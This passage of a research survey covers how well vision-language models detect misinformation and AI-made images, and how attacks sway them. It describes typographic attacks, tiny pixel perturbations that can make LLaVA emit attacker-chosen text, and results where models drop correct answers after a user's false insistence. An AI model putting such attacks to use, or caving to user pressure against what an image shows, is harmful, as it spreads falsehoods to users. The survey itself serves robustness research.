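Without evidence, GPT-4o labelled almost half of the true posts false. Most of the events couldn't have been in its training data, and it apparently tended to label unfamiliar news false. Its 70.8% score must come from something other than recall of the events, such as oddities in the image, implausible claims or writing style. Style is plausible because the true posts all came from professional newsrooms and the false ones didn't. The researchers matched the two groups by topic and by image, but their writing could still differ.

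Searching for the post's words raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 16.3 points, but only because the model called fewer true posts false (3 of 120, down from 59). It also caught fewer of the 120 false posts, 92 instead of 109.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the losses to out-of-context images, such as the bridge photograph. A search for "railway bridge destroyed Russia-Ukraine war" would find many reports about the war, which would make the caption more believable without revealing anything about the photograph. Only a search for the image could find a copy from June 2020. Image search was also the only kind of search in the table that helped Gemini catch noticeably more false posts.

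Evidence did not always improve accuracy, although the researchers write that every type consistently did. GPT-4o's score fell slightly, to 69.2%, when its evidence was images found through questions that a language model had written about the post. Qwen-VL-7B, a much smaller model, scored 60.8% without evidence and did worse with five of the eight types tested. Evidence apparently helps only if the model can tell which parts of it matter. GPT-4o's score also rose slightly, to 88.3%, after the researchers removed pages from untrustworthy sites.

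Evidence raised a strong model's score on recent events by up to 16 points, but did not reliably help a weak model. Better perception and instruction-following probably explain much of GPT-4V's lead over BLIP-2, though memory may have contributed. The effect of memory is the least certain, because measuring it would require matched posts from before and after a model's training. XFacta's posts are all too recent for GPT-4o to have memorized, but models from late 2026 may have memorized many of them, so the researchers plan to keep adding posts.

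### New outlets and later events

News changes constantly, so a detector will be used on stories unlike those it was trained on. In *Out-of-Context Misinformation Detection via Variational Domain-Invariant Learning with Test-Time Training*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treated each of the four outlets in NewsCLIPpings as a separate domain. They trained their detector, which builds on BLIP-2's features, with and without labelled examples from the test outlet.

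| Outlet tested | Labels from all four outlets | Labels from the other three | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | 74.9% | 71.8% | 3.0 |
| Guardian | 78.2% | 77.2% | 1.1 |
| USA Today | 84.5% | 82.8% | 1.7 |
| Washington Post | 80.7% | 79.8% | 1.0 |

The losses are small, but the left-out outlet wasn't completely new to the detector. It trained on that outlet's photographs and captions without their labels, and it kept learning from its own most confident answers during testing. In a related experiment with two training outlets, switching off this learning during testing lowered the score by another 1 to 3 points.

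All four outlets publish in English, and the same program made all the mismatched pairs. Yang and colleagues give the arrival of new topics as a reason for their method, but their experiment varies only the publisher. It doesn't test events that happened after the training data ended.

Accuracy falls further when the method of making false pairs changes. MUSE recognised 87.7% of the mismatched pairs in NewsCLIPpings but only 70.8% of VERITE's swapped photographs and almost none of its miscaptioned ones. For AI-made images, *Humor, Art, or Misinformation?* (Skoularikis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy fell from 96.6% on artificial examples to 71.6% on real posts.

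General-purpose models seem to perform better under such changes. Liu and colleagues combined three specialised detectors, for false text, false images and mismatches, and tested the combination on telling real image-text pairs from false ones in *MMFakeBench*. It had an F1 of 47.6%, compared with 67.2% for LLaVA-1.6 and 74.0% for GPT-4V. Both models were prompted to check in stages, and neither had been trained specifically to detect misinformation.

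XFacta gives the most direct evidence on events that happened after a model was trained. GPT-4o scored 70.8% on such events without a search, but XFacta doesn't show how much better it would have done on older ones. Its errors suggest that a model that hasn't heard of an event may mistake a true report for a hoax, especially when the event is surprising, as the biggest news stories often are.

### Why most flags would be wrong

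Half of the posts in XFacta and half of the pairs in NewsCLIPpings are false. The share on a real platform is probably much smaller, so a model with the same error rates would be wrong about more of the posts it flags as false.

Suppose 20 posts in 1,000 are false and a detector is right 80% of the time on both true and false posts. It catches 16 of the 20 false posts. It also flags 20% of the 980 true ones, which is 196. Of the 212 flagged posts, only 16 are false, so about 7.5% of the flags are right. In general,

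share of flags that are right = false posts caught / (false posts caught + true posts flagged)

The same calculation works for the measured detectors, if we assume that their accuracy on each class would carry over to the platform:

| Detector | False posts caught, of 20 | True posts flagged, of 980 | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate on both classes | 16.0 | 196 | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o without evidence | 18.2 | 482 | 3.6% |
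| GPT-4o with text found from the post's words | 15.3 | 24.5 | 38.5% |
| MUSE, if all the false posts are miscaptioned photographs | 2.5 | 98.6 | 2.5% |

MUSE's flags would be almost useless here, since picking posts at random would be right 2% of the time. The search helps GPT-4o far more than the rise in accuracy from 70.8% to 87.1% suggests. It makes the model's flags about ten times as reliable, because there are so many true posts and the search clears nearly all of them.

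The 38.5% is uncertain because it depends on three errors among 120 true posts. The real error rate could plausibly be as high as 7%, in which case only about 18% of the flags would be right. The true posts in XFacta also came from large news organisations, whose stories are easy to confirm. Most people post about things that no newspaper covers, so a search would confirm fewer of their true posts.

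### What the optimists can point to

Low precision matters less if the detector is only used to choose which posts a person should check. With GPT-4o's figures from the last table, a fact-checker who reviewed the 40 flagged posts would find about 15 of the 20 false ones. Reviewing 40 posts at random would turn up less than one on average. Even the detector that is 80% accurate would reduce the number of posts to review from 1,000 to 212 and miss only 4 false ones. Xiao and colleagues use their detector this way. It flags new posts with a preliminary assessment, and human reviewers decide which to add to the dataset.

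Explanations could make that review faster. *Towards Explainable Bilingual Multimodal Misinformation Detection and Localization* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents BiMi, a detector for news images with Chinese and English subtitles. BiMi reads the subtitles, searches Google for them, adds the top three results to its prompt and writes an explanation with its verdict. It beat other systems by up to 8.9 points in accuracy, though this gain reflects special training as well as the search.

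Its explanations also scored up to 2.5 points higher on BERTScore, but this is weak evidence that they would help a fact-checker, because Llama's explanations of black images also scored well. A link to a dated copy of the photograph is more useful than a fluent explanation because a person can check it in a minute.

Such a link can also prove the caption false. If the bridge photograph was online in June 2020, it can't show damage from 2022, however well the caption fits. This is the best argument for retrieval, and the model doesn't need to recognise a bridge in Murmansk. It does need to read the pages it finds, compare dates and identify those that only repeat the claim. Language models have improved quickly at these tasks, so the scores of GPT-4V and GPT-4o probably understate what current systems can do. XFacta's comparison also added one kind of evidence at a time, whereas a fact-checker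 would search for both the words and the photograph.

Retrieving an earlier copy of a photograph can prove its caption false, but failing to find one doesn't prove the caption true. The photograph may have come from a private account, or the search engine may have missed it. With breaking news, the first reports may also all rely on the same post. *SAFE-MR* therefore treats whether there is enough evidence to judge a claim as a separate question. A detector that can answer only "real" or "fake" has to guess in such cases, when it would be more useful to tell readers that nobody has confirmed the caption yet.

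## Misleading text, altered pixels and AI-made images

Average accuracy poorly predicts how a model handles inputs meant to make it fail. In one test, 11 vision-language models changed almost half of their correct answers after a single misleading message. In another, pixel changes too small to notice cut a model's accuracy on VQAv2 from 74.5% to zero. AI-made images pose a different problem, because a model can describe one correctly and still misjudge where it came from.

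### When someone searches for failures

Suppose a model answers a question about the beach snapshot correctly for 95% of the copies people might upload, such as crops and compressed files. If its errors are independent, someone who tries 20 copies has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one wrong answer. Someone who can calculate which changes to the image make the model fail may need only one attempt.

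Researchers therefore use a stricter measure:

accuracy under attack = share of images for which the model is right on every version the attacker may use

A model's accuracy under attack depends on which altered versions of an image the attacker may use, for example only those that look the same to a person. Nobody can test every version, so researchers search for one that the model gets wrong and count the image as a failure if they find it. A better search might find more failures, so the true accuracy may be lower than the reported one.

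### False statements about what a picture shows

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, tested what happens when a user contradicts a correct answer. They sampled 2,000 multiple-choice questions from A-OKVQA, whose questions about photographs also require some knowledge of the world, and kept the 920 that all 11 models they tested answered correctly. For each question, they picked the wrong option that was most plausible according to the models.

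Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote four kinds of message in support of the wrong option. One question was about the position of the highest bird in a photograph. The bird was flying, but the messages claimed it was sitting. One asserted this without support, one cited false details such as folded wings, one claimed expertise in image processing, and one used emotional language about the bird's tranquillity. The researchers checked the messages by hand and replaced the faulty ones. The collection is called ConText-VQA.

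A model that kept its correct answer got another message of the same kind, up to four in total. The table shows the percentage of answers that were still correct. The first five columns of figures show the results after one message.

| Model | Insistence | Argument | Claimed expertise | Emotional language | Average | Average after up to four messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.3 | 90.7 | 93.8 | 91.6 | 84.6 | 79.4 |
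| GPT-4o | 26.4 | 79.6 | 86.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 | 66.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 75.6 | 45.4 | 58.7 | 79.1 | 64.7 | 50.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.8 | 42.6 | 59.1 | 73.9 | 64.4 | 56.6 |
| InternVL3-2B | 71.5 | 44.9 | 55.9 | 72.7 | 61.3 | 44.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 75.0 | 43.4 | 54.8 | 63.3 | 59.1 | 36.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 31.6 | 49.6 | 52.5 | 64.6 | 49.6 | 35.3 |
| InternVL3-1B | 38.2 | 38.4 | 44.7 | 47.1 | 42.1 | 25.9 |
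| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 20.8 | 19.2 | 25.6 | 55.6 | 30.3 | 18.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.3 | 10.5 | 16.6 | 23.3 | 27.4 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.9 | 14.0 | 16.7 | 17.5 | 16.3 | 12.0 |

One message lowered average accuracy from 100% to about 52%, and later messages had less effect. Larger models usually did better than smaller ones from the same family. A model's initial accuracy was a poor predictor of its accuracy under pressure. GPT-4o answered 86.4% of the original 2,000 questions correctly and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 86.9%, but after up to four messages, GPT-4o kept 66.5% of its correct answers and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 22.0%.

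GPT-4o kept about 80% or more of its answers against each of the three more elaborate kinds of message, but only 26% when the user just insisted. Zhang and colleagues suggest that commercial models are especially vulnerable to insistence because developers tune them to follow instructions. The table supports this for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but insistence was the least effective message against Gemini 2.5 Flash.

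Models could also become confident in the wrong answer. Before any persuasion, InternVL3-8B assigned a probability below 25% to 98.9% of the wrong options it later accepted. Afterwards, 28.7% of those options were in the highest confidence band. Reminding the four commercial models to check the image raised their accuracy after one persuasive message by only 4 to 9 points.

Every question started with a correct answer, so a model that ignored all corrections would score 100%, even though users who correct a model are often right. Every message also argued for the wrong option, so we don't know how many answers would have changed after a neutral request to try again. The models date from 2025 or earlier and ran without their reasoning modes, so current assistants may do better. The results still raise concerns about misinformation, because a false caption should be easiest to detect when it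 contradicts something visible.

### Words inside the picture

Misleading text can also be part of the image. *QuISE* (2026), a paper on defending models against such text, traces the research back to 2021, when Goh and colleagues showed that CLIP could classify an image by a written label instead of the object shown. CLIP's training probably encourages this, because web captions often repeat the words on a sign or package, and reading those words helps CLIP match the picture with its caption.

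For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed 1,162 objects next to notes with unrelated handwritten words, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". They also made copies of the photos with the writing covered. Each model had to choose between the object's name and the written word, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Accuracy, writing covered | Accuracy, writing visible |
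|---|---|---|
| CLIP, a large version | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| SigLIP, a smaller model | 99.2% | 81.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 7 billion weights | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 34 billion weights | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

When the writing was visible, CLIP chose the written word about two-thirds of the time. Both LLaVA models use the same image encoder as this CLIP model, but the larger one made far fewer mistakes, so a stronger language model can apparently make up for some of the encoder's weakness. Size alone isn't enough, though, since Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion weights, scored only 71.0%.

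Training data also affected scores, which ranged from 68% to 92% among models of one design. A model trained on an unfiltered web collection scored 88.7%, while one trained only on pairs from that collection that OpenAI's CLIP had rated as good matches scored 71.2%. Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that this filtering passed CLIP's weakness on to the second model.

Newer models are still easy to sway when the picture doesn't clearly show the answer, so GPT-4o's small loss doesn't mean the problem is nearly solved. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection*, asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 whether images were real or AI-generated. They then added text or a logo to the images that each model had classified correctly. The table shows how many verdicts changed.

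| Addition to the image | GPT-5.4: real called fake | GPT-5.4: fake called real | Sonnet 5: real called fake | Sonnet 5: fake called real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two random words | 6.7% | 3.9% | 8.9% | 6.9% |
| A label with the wrong verdict | 32.9% | 45.2% | 61.0% | 37.2% |
| The most effective of four misleading additions | 79.5% | 57.8% | 97.4% | 40.2% |

Random words had little effect, so most of the changes came from what the added words meant, not from their covering part of the picture. A deceiver could use both kinds of error, either to pass off a fake as real or to discredit a genuine photograph.

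Text in an image can also be good evidence, since a watermark may correctly identify the program that made the image. In two specialised detectors, adding the correct label fixed more than 60% of the errors Lee and colleagues examined, but anyone can add a label, including a false one.

More capable models weren't reliably harder to mislead. Lee and colleagues compared three models with and without step-by-step reasoning, and reasoning made the misleading additions more effective in 42 of 48 comparisons. Larger versions of the open model Qwen3.5 were more accurate on unaltered images but often easier to mislead. These findings seem to conflict with the LLaVA results, possibly because a clock is plainly visible and an image's origin usually isn't. When the answer isn't visible, a model that is better at finding clues may rely more on the text.

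### Pixel changes too small to notice

A digital image usually stores three colour values per pixel, each from 0 to 255. In the most common kind of attack, no value may change by more than a few steps:

|new value − old value| ≤ ε, for every value in the image

Papers write a limit of four steps as ε = 4/255. People rarely notice changes this small, but an attack chooses them together to push the model towards an error. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) reports that a strong attack limited to one step (ε = 1/255) reduced CLIP's average accuracy on 14 datasets from 62.03% to 0.05%.

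*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compared such attacks with other changes to the test images. Its benchmark, RoZ, includes the seven natural distribution shifts on which CLIP's developers had tested the model, three synthetic shifts and 11 attacks. The synthetic shifts alter ImageNet photographs with effects such as noise, blur or artistic textures. Ten of the attacks change pixel values slightly, and the other adds the name of a wrong category to the picture.

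Wang and colleagues compared CLIP with supervised models of the same design, trained on ImageNet's labels. The table shows one CLIP model and its supervised counterpart. They tested the pixel attacks on a sample of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with ε = 8/255.

| Test | Supervised model | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unaltered | 84.2% | 66.9% |
| Seven natural shifts, average | 58.8% | 62.3% |
| Four attacks using the model's weights | 0.5–16.1% | 0–6.7% |
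| Four attacks calculated on another model | 78.9–80.2% | 62.6–64.6% |
| Two attacks using only the model's outputs | 75.5–75.6% | 42.8–43.5% |
| Wrong category names added to the picture | 80.1% | 45.6% |

CLIP outperformed the supervised models on the natural shifts despite its much lower ImageNet accuracy, so its effective robustness was high. On the synthetic shifts and attacks, CLIP models averaged about 12 points below the supervised models.

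Part of that gap comes from CLIP's lower accuracy on unaltered photographs. Attacks calculated on another model lowered this CLIP model's accuracy by only about 2 to 4 points, no more than they lowered the supervised model's. Attacks that used only the target model's outputs lowered CLIP's accuracy by about 24 points and the supervised model's by about 9, which is better evidence that CLIP has a special weakness. When the attacker had the weights, both models failed on most images.

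The added category names affected CLIP much more than the supervised model because the supervised model had never learned to connect written words with its categories. The words affected it only by covering part of the image.

Wang and colleagues also suspected that data overlap explained some of CLIP's success on natural shifts. They removed test images that were similar to images in YFCC100M, which supplied part of CLIP's training data. CLIP's accuracy then fell on ImageNetV2 but rose on Stylized ImageNet, one of the synthetic sets. They concluded that overlap could explain at least part of CLIP's robustness.

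This is weak evidence, because images with similar copies on the web may also be easier to recognise. ImageNetV2 is also poorly suited to explaining CLIP's lead, since CLIP scored below the matching supervised model there in all four pairs. The retraining experiment by Mayilvahanan and colleagues is better evidence. In that experiment, similar pictures explained only a small part of CLIP's lead on sketches.

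### One encoder, several vulnerable models

Many vision-language models use CLIP's image encoder, so the language model receives only that encoder's output. If a small pixel change makes the output resemble that of a different scene, the language model may be unable to detect the error.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Robust CLIP* with LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo, which combine the same CLIP encoder with different language models. Both scored zero on VQAv2 under attacks with ε = 4/255. The researchers then replaced the encoder with a more robust version, without retraining the rest of either model.

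They trained this version on ImageNet photographs without labels. For each photograph x, a search found the altered copy z, within the permitted limit, that moved the new encoder's output furthest from the original encoder's output for x. Training then reduced that distance:

loss = max over permitted z of ‖new encoder(z) − original encoder(x)‖²

The loss makes the encoder treat an altered picture like the original and keeps its outputs close to those the rest of the model can already use. Training took about 0.2% of the computing power used to train CLIP. The table gives accuracy on VQAv2.

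| Image encoder | LLaVA, unaltered | LLaVA, attacked | OpenFlamingo, unaltered | OpenFlamingo, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.5% | 0.0% | 48.5% | 0.0% |
| Trained on changes of up to 2 steps | 71.7% | 23.0% | 47.0% | 17.2% |
| Trained on changes of up to 4 steps | 68.3% | 30.5% | 46.1% | 21.0% |

Replacing the encoder helped both models, which is good evidence that it was a shared weak point. The researchers attacked each model separately, so this doesn't show that the same altered picture would always fool both.

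Training LLaVA on pixel changes of up to 4 steps lowered its accuracy on ordinary pictures by about 6 points and raised its accuracy under attack by 30.5 points, to 30.5%. That is still a poor result. A model that Goyal and colleagues tested without the pictures scored 41.40% on VQAv2, and altering the pictures couldn't have affected that score.

The attacks could also make LLaVA output text chosen by the attacker, including a web link instead of a caption. Someone could use this to spread false information through an assistant by posting a normal-looking picture. The encoders trained on changes of up to 4 steps resisted these targeted attacks.

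Later methods have improved the trade-off. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports a version of CLIP that beats Schlarmann and colleagues' method by an average of 2.5% on unaltered images and 6.4% under attack. This version still does worse than standard CLIP on unaltered images.

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) trained LLaVA to work with encoders that were trained on attacked image-text pairs from the start. This raised VQA accuracy under strong attacks by an average of 11.7% over replacement encoders like Schlarmann and colleagues'. Training a standard LLaVA on attacked images instead made it worse on both altered and unaltered images. Such training seems to help only if the encoder is already robust.

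Malik and colleagues also found a defence that needs much less compute. Making strong random changes to each picture before the model processed it raised a standard model's accuracy under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models. However, they tested this only against attackers who didn't know about the changes, and an attacker who knew could try to compensate for them.

Misleading text in images may need a different remedy. Westerhoff and colleagues gave LLaVA an encoder that had done better on their handwritten notes and trained it in the usual way. The resulting model was not clearly more robust to such notes and was less accurate overall.

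### Is this image real?

A general model can act as a zero-shot detector of AI-made images if someone asks it whether a photograph is real. *Visual Language Models as Zero-Shot Deepfake Detectors* (Pirogov, 2025) tested this on 30,000 photographs of celebrities and 30,000 fakes made by swapping their faces. Pirogov works at Sumsub, an identity-verification company.

Pirogov used the probabilities of the answers "yes" and "no" to the question "Is this photo real?" instead of only the more likely answer:

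fake score = P(no) / (P(no) + P(yes))

If "no" has a probability of 0.65 and "yes" 0.20, the score is about 0.76. With these scores, InstructBLIP, a version of BLIP-2 trained to follow instructions, reached a ROC AUC of 81.3, where chance is 50. Idefics2 reached 80.6 and LLaVA-1.6 reached 74.2. The best of six dedicated detectors that had not trained on these images, SBI, reached 93.6. Another reached 75.2, and the other four were between 46.9 and 58.9.

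The best general model beat five of the six dedicated detectors but lost clearly to the sixth. Pirogov also reports 75.3% accuracy for InstructBLIP, but that figure is less strictly zero-shot because it uses the score threshold that worked best on the labelled test images. With plain yes/no answers, its accuracy was 68.0%. All the fakes came from one face-swapping program, so the ranking might differ for other fakes.

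*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) used more varied and recent images. It tested five commercial detectors, seven general models and 24 open-source detectors on 21 real photographs and 79 fakes chosen to be difficult. The fakes included face swaps, stills from the video generators Sora and Veo 3, and genuine photographs partly edited with AI.

Calling every image fake would give 79% accuracy on this collection. The researchers therefore ranked the detectors by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

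MCC = (a × d − b × c) / √((a + b)(a + c)(d + b)(d + c))

Here a is the number of fakes caught, b the number of real photographs called fake, c the number of fakes missed and d the number of real photographs accepted as real. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that labels every image the same way scores 0.

| Detector | Type | Fakes caught | Real photographs accepted | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
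| Neural Defend | Commercial | 98.7% | 85.7% | 0.876 |
| Reality Defender | Commercial | 83.5% | 90.5% | 0.646 |
| Gemini | General | 51.9% | 95.2% | 0.389 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General | 35.4% | 100% | 0.322 |
| Best open-source detector by MCC | Open-source | 54.4% | 81.0% | 0.289 |
| OpenAI's GPT | General | 22.8% | 90.5% | 0.135 |
| GLM-5.2 | General | 89.9% | 0% | −0.152 |

Two commercial detectors did far better than the other systems, but other detectors built for the task did poorly. The other three commercial products caught only 25% to 35% of the fakes, and the median open-source detector had an MCC of 0.062. Most general models rarely raised a false alarm but missed many fakes. GLM-5.2 did the opposite and called every real photograph fake, so its 71% accuracy is misleading.

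With only 21 real photographs, one mistake changes the false-alarm rate by almost 5 percentage points. Each detector also ran only once, so small differences between detectors mean little.

Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern on much larger samples. On a test set called Ivy-Fake, GPT-5.4 correctly labelled 97.2% of the real images but only 48.7% of the fakes. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly labelled 97.9% of the real images and 41.8% of the fakes. Ivy-xDetector, a specialised model, did better on the fakes (80.9%) but worse on the real images (85.7%). It came from the same project as the test set, which may have helped. Another specialised model, Veritas++, correctly labelled just 40.4% of the fakes on Ivy-Fake but 84.0% on an older set, GenImage.

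### New generators

Detectors often learn traces left by the generators that made their training images, and a new generator may leave different traces. Deshmukh and colleagues give this as the main reason the open-source detectors did poorly, since most of them were trained on images from older generators. Ten of the 24 had an MCC of zero or below.

Their test can't isolate the effect of newer generators, because the images were also difficult in other ways. For example, 78 of the 100 were at most 256 pixels on the longer side, which removes fine detail. Detectors can also fail on fakes from an older generator if those fakes differ from the ones they trained on. Pirogov's fakes came from SimSwap, a 2020 program older than most of the six dedicated detectors in that study, yet four of the six did little or no better than chance.

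General models don't depend on examples from one generator, which may explain why they did relatively well in Pirogov's study. But DRCT, an open-source detector, reached a ROC AUC of 86.6 on VendorBench-100, compared with 79.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, the best general model on this measure. DRCT caught only 35.4% of the fakes because many scored below its default threshold. A lower threshold could catch more fakes but would also cause more false alarms.

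### Why a good description doesn't reveal an image's origin

A model can succeed at matching, question answering and entailment without any information about how an image was made. If an AI image generator produces a picture of a woman in a yellow raincoat throwing a stick for a brown dog on a beach, the best caption is the same as for a real photo of the same scene, and "a stick" is the right answer to what she is throwing.

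Captions rarely mention whether a camera or a program made an image, so a model learns little about an image's origin from training on them. CLIP is trained to produce similar outputs for pictures that fit the same text, even if they differ in fine texture or one has a faint seam around a face. According to Deshmukh and colleagues, AI edits to real photographs are especially hard to detect because nearly all of the picture is authentic.

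Pirogov fine-tuned InstructBLIP on a different set of face swaps, changing only the Q-Former between the image encoder and the language model. This raised its ROC AUC on the original test from 81.3 to 92.1. Since the encoder didn't change, its output must already have contained traces of face swapping that the zero-shot model didn't fully use.

A careful description can expose a fake image that contains a visible mistake, such as a dog with five legs. But the models Vo and colleagues tested in 2025 usually gave the normal number of legs for such animals, so they would usually have missed the mistake. Such mistakes will probably become rarer as image generators improve.

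Other methods record an image's origin directly. Content Credentials attach signed information about a file's source, and Google's SynthID adds an invisible watermark when a program generates an image. These records help only if the maker of the image uses them, so a missing mark doesn't prove that a photograph is genuine. Even reliable proof that a camera took a picture would not show that the picture is being used out of context.
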